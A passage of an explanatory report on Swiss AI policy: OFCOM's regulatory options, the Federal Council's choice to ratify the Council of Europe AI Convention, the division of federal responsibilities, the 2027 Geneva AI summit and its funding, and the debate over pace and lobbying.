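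The fourth analysis, on economic and European policy, had the least evidence. OFCOM found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the AI Act. It had better evidence on the agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product tests. The agreement covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial products by value, and the AI Act affects 12 of its 20 product sectors, including machinery, toys and medical devices. A Swiss manufacturer of a lift with a high-risk AI component, for example, would need a second assessment in the EU and a representative there. At the time, the EU planned to apply these requirements from August 2027.

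### The three options

OFCOM judged the options by three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a location for innovation, protecting fundamental rights, and increasing public trust in AI. It concluded that current rules could not meet these aims satisfactorily, which was a more critical assessment than the working group's in 2019. The options build on one another, so even the most far-reaching would leave room for separate rules in individual sectors.

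#### Continue sector by sector

Under this option, each office would keep adapting the laws in its own field. Switzerland would not ratify the AI Convention or adopt a general AI law. This approach deals with problems where they arise, leaves businesses plenty of freedom and would probably cost the least.

Its weakness is in handling problems that all sectors share. If the banking and energy offices each wrote their own rules on explaining automated decisions, for example, a company active in both fields might face conflicting duties, and people in a third field might have no protection. OFCOM thought this would damage trust and make the three aims difficult to meet.

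#### Ratify the AI Convention

Ratification would commit Switzerland to an international standard and lead to common rules on transparency, risk assessment and oversight. Parliament would have to approve it, and opponents could demand a popular vote. OFCOM described two versions:

| Subject | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Possible for systems the state uses | Possible for private systems too |
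| Risk and impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited circle of private ones | More private bodies and more detail, perhaps with confirmation by an authority |
| Supervisors' powers | Investigation, without binding decisions or penalties | Possibly binding decisions and penalties |
| Coordination | An existing office or network | Possibly a new office |

OFCOM's main argument for ratification is that it would protect fundamental rights in a coordinated way while leaving Switzerland free to decide how. The minimum version would place most duties on the state and so protect people less well against private companies. The more extensive version would protect them better but impose more requirements on business.

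For the minimum version, OFCOM proposed relying as far as possible on existing supervisors, such as the financial market authority, the data protection commissioner and, for telecommunications, ComCom. It did not propose itself as the national AI regulator.

#### Follow the EU AI Act as well

The third option would add product rules modelled on the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. The Act imposes no new duties for most minimal-risk systems and sets transparency requirements for limited-risk ones. High-risk systems need safeguards such as good data and detailed documentation before they reach the market. The Act prohibits a few uses, including certain forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour.

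The main attraction is access to the EU market. If the two sides extended their agreement on product tests to AI, Swiss manufacturers could avoid the second assessment. Companies that already sell AI systems in the EU would probably face little extra cost, since they have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

But Switzerland could secure this benefit only if the EU agreed to extend the agreement, which OFCOM considered possible from 2028 at the earliest, once a wider package of treaties with the EU was in force. Until then, Swiss companies would bear the new duties without gaining easier access. The rules would also bind companies that sell only in Switzerland, and OFCOM could not estimate how many products that would affect. As a rough guide to the cost, it cited the EU's forecast that compliance could take up to 4 or 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, with conformity assessments adding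 another 2 to 5 per cent.

OFCOM did not formally recommend an option, but its reasoning favoured ratification. It doubted that the sectoral approach could meet the government's aims, and the main benefit of the third option depended on the EU. OFCOM had a stake in the treaty, since one of its senior officials had chaired the negotiations. But the FOJ had examined the gaps in Swiss law, and the agencies' survey replies also supported common rules. The Federal Council chose ratification on the day the overview appeared.

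## Who does what on AI since February 2025

On 12 February 2025, the day it received OFCOM's overview, the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention. Where the treaty requires changes to Swiss law, the Council also decided to make them sector by sector as far as possible. Rules for all sectors are to cover only central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as industry solutions and self-declaration agreements, are to complement the law.

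The decision combines two of the overview's options. It accepts the treaty, which the purely sectoral option would have left unratified, but like that option it favours separate laws for each field. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the fundamental rights to be protected include economic freedom. Companies can therefore also appeal to fundamental rights when they object to a rule.

It is still unclear how much of the law will apply to all sectors. The government named transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as the bill's main subjects. All four come up in banking, health care and policing, so the FOJ may find it hard to treat them sector by sector.

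Albert Rösti signed the AI Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, as Burkhalter notes in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. The signature expresses an intention to join, but the treaty will bind Switzerland only after ratification.

### The division of work

The Federal Council gave the bill to the Federal Department of Justice and Police, to which the FOJ belongs, and the non-binding measures to DETEC. Within the departments, individual offices do the work. Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* and a companion page, Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, list the responsibilities:

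| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| FOJ | Drafts the binding bill that implements the AI Convention |
| OFCOM | Leads the work on non-binding measures |
| Directorate of International Law | Handles international AI regulation and works with the FOJ and OFCOM on putting it into Swiss law |
| Federal Chancellery | Sets strategy and requirements for AI used inside the administration |
| Data protection commissioner | Monitors compliance with the Data Protection Act |
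| Institute of Intellectual Property | Assesses the effects on copyright and patent law |

OFCOM also contributes to the bill, and the FOJ to the non-binding measures. OFCOM has to write an implementation plan for those measures with the FOJ, the foreign ministry and the economics department. The plan must consider whether the Swiss approach is compatible with those of the country's main trading partners. A voluntary Swiss code written without regard to the EU's AI Act could leave exporters documenting the same product twice.

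The Federal Chancellery has an implementation plan, separate from OFCOM's, that covers only the administration's own use of AI, for example to forecast electricity consumption or analyse customs declarations. Since 1 February 2026 the Chancellery has also run the contact point for federal offices with questions about AI.

A federal office that wants to introduce a chatbot would turn to the Chancellery. An insurance association that wants common rules for how its members use AI could draw on OFCOM's material. A customer who suspects that an insurer's AI system misuses personal data would go to the data protection commissioner.

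### OFCOM's two documents of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the state of the work and OFCOM's first results, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Taking note of a document gives it no legal force. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* describes the two documents OFCOM published.

The first is a report on sectoral measures for regulating AI. OFCOM surveyed all federal bodies and used the replies to summarise the measures under way or planned in different sectors. Its earlier survey, for the 2025 overview, asked agencies about problems and their openness to common rules. The new survey follows up on the government's choice of a mainly sectoral approach.

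That choice makes such a report necessary, because a common list makes it easier to find conflicts and gaps between separate laws. However, OFCOM cannot order another office to fix them, and the list depends on what the offices report about themselves. Planned measures may also be delayed or dropped.

The second document is a guide for an AI code (*Handreichung für einen KI-Kodex*). OFCOM intends it as a toolkit for associations and companies that want to set up voluntary measures. The government has in mind sector dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. Taking part in a dialogue commits a company to very little, but if it makes a public promise, customers and journalists can check whether it keeps it.

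No company has to use the guide, and OFCOM cannot penalise one that ignores it or breaks its own code. An association could still make its code a condition of membership, and a large customer could write it into contracts. But the companies most willing to adopt a code are probably those that already take care, so voluntary measures are likely to have the least effect on the companies that pose the greatest risks.

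OFCOM argues that combining law with voluntary measures provides legal certainty while taking account of how quickly AI develops. The second point is convincing, because an association can revise a code in a few months, while a Swiss law takes years to amend. But voluntary measures alone would not satisfy the AI Convention, as the FOJ had already found.

### The timetable

The FOJ was supposed to have its bill ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but the consultation is now planned for spring 2027. Swiss IT Magazine, which reported the new date, gave no reason for the delay, and no official explanation was found. The FOJ had already begun to gather opinions in 2025. Expedition Zukunft's *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025* summarises a participatory working day on implementing the treaty.

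Consultation is an early stage of lawmaking. The draft platform law went out for consultation in October 2025 and can take effect in 2029 at the earliest. At the same pace, the AI bill would become law around the middle of 2030.

OFCOM's implementation plan is also due by the end of 2026. The two October documents are first results. By early December, there was no public sign that the Federal Council had adopted the plan.

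The voluntary measures are therefore further along than the binding ones. An association that writes a code now cannot know which duties the law will impose, and may have to rewrite the code once the bill appears. But the FOJ could learn from early codes which rules companies find workable before parliament makes any of them compulsory.

### What the federal auditors found

*Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), by the Federal Audit Office (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle), examined how well the administration was prepared to use AI. It covered the Federal Chancellery, the Federal Statistical Office, the government's main IT provider and OFCOM. The audit was part of a European exercise involving ten countries.

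The auditors found a solid institutional framework and well over 100 AI projects, but hardly any connection between the two. Central bodies wrote strategies and rules while individual offices started projects on their own initiative. Most projects collected and processed information, and few helped to make administrative decisions, perhaps because such decisions raise harder legal questions, such as who is liable for a wrong one. The auditors also noted a lack of flagship projects that would show the public how the government uses AI responsibly in sensitive areas.

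The auditors assessed OFCOM favourably. They considered the mixture of binding and non-binding rules appropriate and the next steps clearly defined, but found the federal AI guidelines worded too generally to help project teams recognise practical risks. Because OFCOM had already noted this problem in its monitoring reports, the auditors asked for nothing further.

This judgement was lenient, because two rounds of monitoring had not led to more specific guidelines. The audit also came too early to assess OFCOM's later work, because the auditors did their fieldwork between 3 February and 28 March 2025, when the Federal Council's decision was at most a few weeks old.

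In its reply, OFCOM agreed that AI projects and the central framework needed better coordination. It wished the auditors had looked more closely at the data that federal AI systems need and at how the government's established data science work fits with AI. It offered to help improve both.

According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, the Federal Council took note of the Chancellery's implementation plan without deciding how to pay for it. In September 2026, Swiss IT Magazine reported that only two million francs were available and that the Chancellery's eight measures would be cut to six.

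### The Geneva summit

OFCOM also leads the preparations for the international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, India. The summits have no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the current host has a say in who comes next. Switzerland therefore lobbied India while helping with its summit, for example by co-chairing working groups.

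The Federal Council decided on 25 June 2025 to seek to host the AI summit in Geneva. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, a set of released DETEC and FDFA papers that includes drafts, shows how the two departments divided the work. DETEC is in charge, with the FDFA's support. OFCOM supplies the project leader, and officials from OFCOM and the FDFA run the individual strands of work.

In October 2025 the organisers presented the project to other federal bodies and to members of the Plateforme Tripartite. They received more than 80 suggestions for topics, but put off choosing the main ones until after the summit in India because AI was changing quickly.

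The plan is for a two-day summit of ministers during a week of other events, with more than 10,000 participants in all. Working groups are to prepare declarations or agreements beforehand. The government wants to present Switzerland as a centre of AI research and a mediator between rival powers. It also wants to defend Geneva's position as a seat of international organisations, because the UN's headquarters is trying to move parts of digital policy to New York.

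#### Who pays

The Federal Council ruled out additional general federal funds. The December 2025 draft budget for the Geneva summit was about 4.9 million francs, or 5.4 million with a reserve. The organisers put the cost of the British summit at about 43 million francs and the French one at about 11 million. The Geneva summit is cheaper partly because ministers rather than heads of government are invited, which reduces security costs. The organisers wanted to hold it alongside AI for Good, an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union, which takes place in Geneva from 21 to 25 June 2027.

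DETEC offered two million francs, and the FDFA offered staff and services worth about 1.4 million. That left a gap of about two million. By the time of the draft progress report, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions had promised 2.5 million, of which 1.75 million was secured by contract or confirmed in writing.

The summit is about rules that affect some of its likely sponsors. A partner that pays at least 250,000 francs may send a speaker to a session of the official programme and two guests to a dinner for senior executives. A partner that pays 5,000 francs gets one entry to the main summit and one to a reception. The government requires sponsors to have a sufficient link to Switzerland and says it treats all interested parties equally. Groups without money can still submit ideas through the Plateforme Tripartite. OFCOM is raising money from businesses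 while preparing voluntary rules for them, though none of this shows that sponsors influence policy.

#### The motion on severe risks

In the autumn session of 2026, the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 other members of the National Council submitted a motion about the Geneva summit. It would instruct the government to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control serious risks from particularly powerful AI.

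The Federal Council rejected the motion in November but partly shared the concern behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still pass the motion, and if both chambers do, the Federal Council has to act on it.

The rejection fits Rösti's earlier position. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that in July Rösti called international governance of AI a positive thing as long as it was "minimal". There is also a diplomatic argument for caution, because a host that demands a binding treaty may find it harder to get the leading powers to take part. At the Paris summit, US Vice-President JD Vance promised to defend American leadership in AI. But the motion asks Switzerland only to start a process, and as host of a summit that brings together ministers from many countries, Switzerland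 is unusually well placed to put the subject on the agenda.

### The dispute over pace and strength

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the government's approach on the day of the decision. In *Bonne nouvelle du Conseil fédéral* (2025), it called for Switzerland to rely on existing law and adapt it only where necessary. It believes that people and companies will benefit fully from AI only if the rules are durable and based on principles. The German version, *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, also praises industry agreements and self-declarations as far-sighted.

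The federation supports its case by quoting OFCOM's overview, which describes Switzerland's technology-neutral laws as a stable foundation in principle. The quotation is accurate but one-sided, because the same overview also found that the law needed changes. A stable foundation is a good reason to amend existing acts instead of starting again, but it does not show that few amendments are needed.

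Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH, an organisation that studies the effects of algorithms on society, has criticised the delay and the influence of lobbying.

Lobbying explains the sectoral approach only in part, if at all. In 2019, the interdepartmental working group had already advised against a general AI law and recommended guidelines and additions to sectoral laws. The Federal Council's 2025 decision went further than that advice by committing Switzerland to a treaty that requires some common rules. Lobbying could still affect the content or timing of the bill, which the FOJ has not finished writing.

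The complaint about delay is stronger, because the gaps the FOJ found in Swiss law will remain until the new law takes effect. The treaty applies primarily to public authorities, whereas OFCOM's guide is for associations and companies. A voluntary industry code will therefore not help someone challenge a decision that a public authority made with the help of AI. For now, the federal administration's own AI guidelines are the nearest, though weak, substitute for the law.
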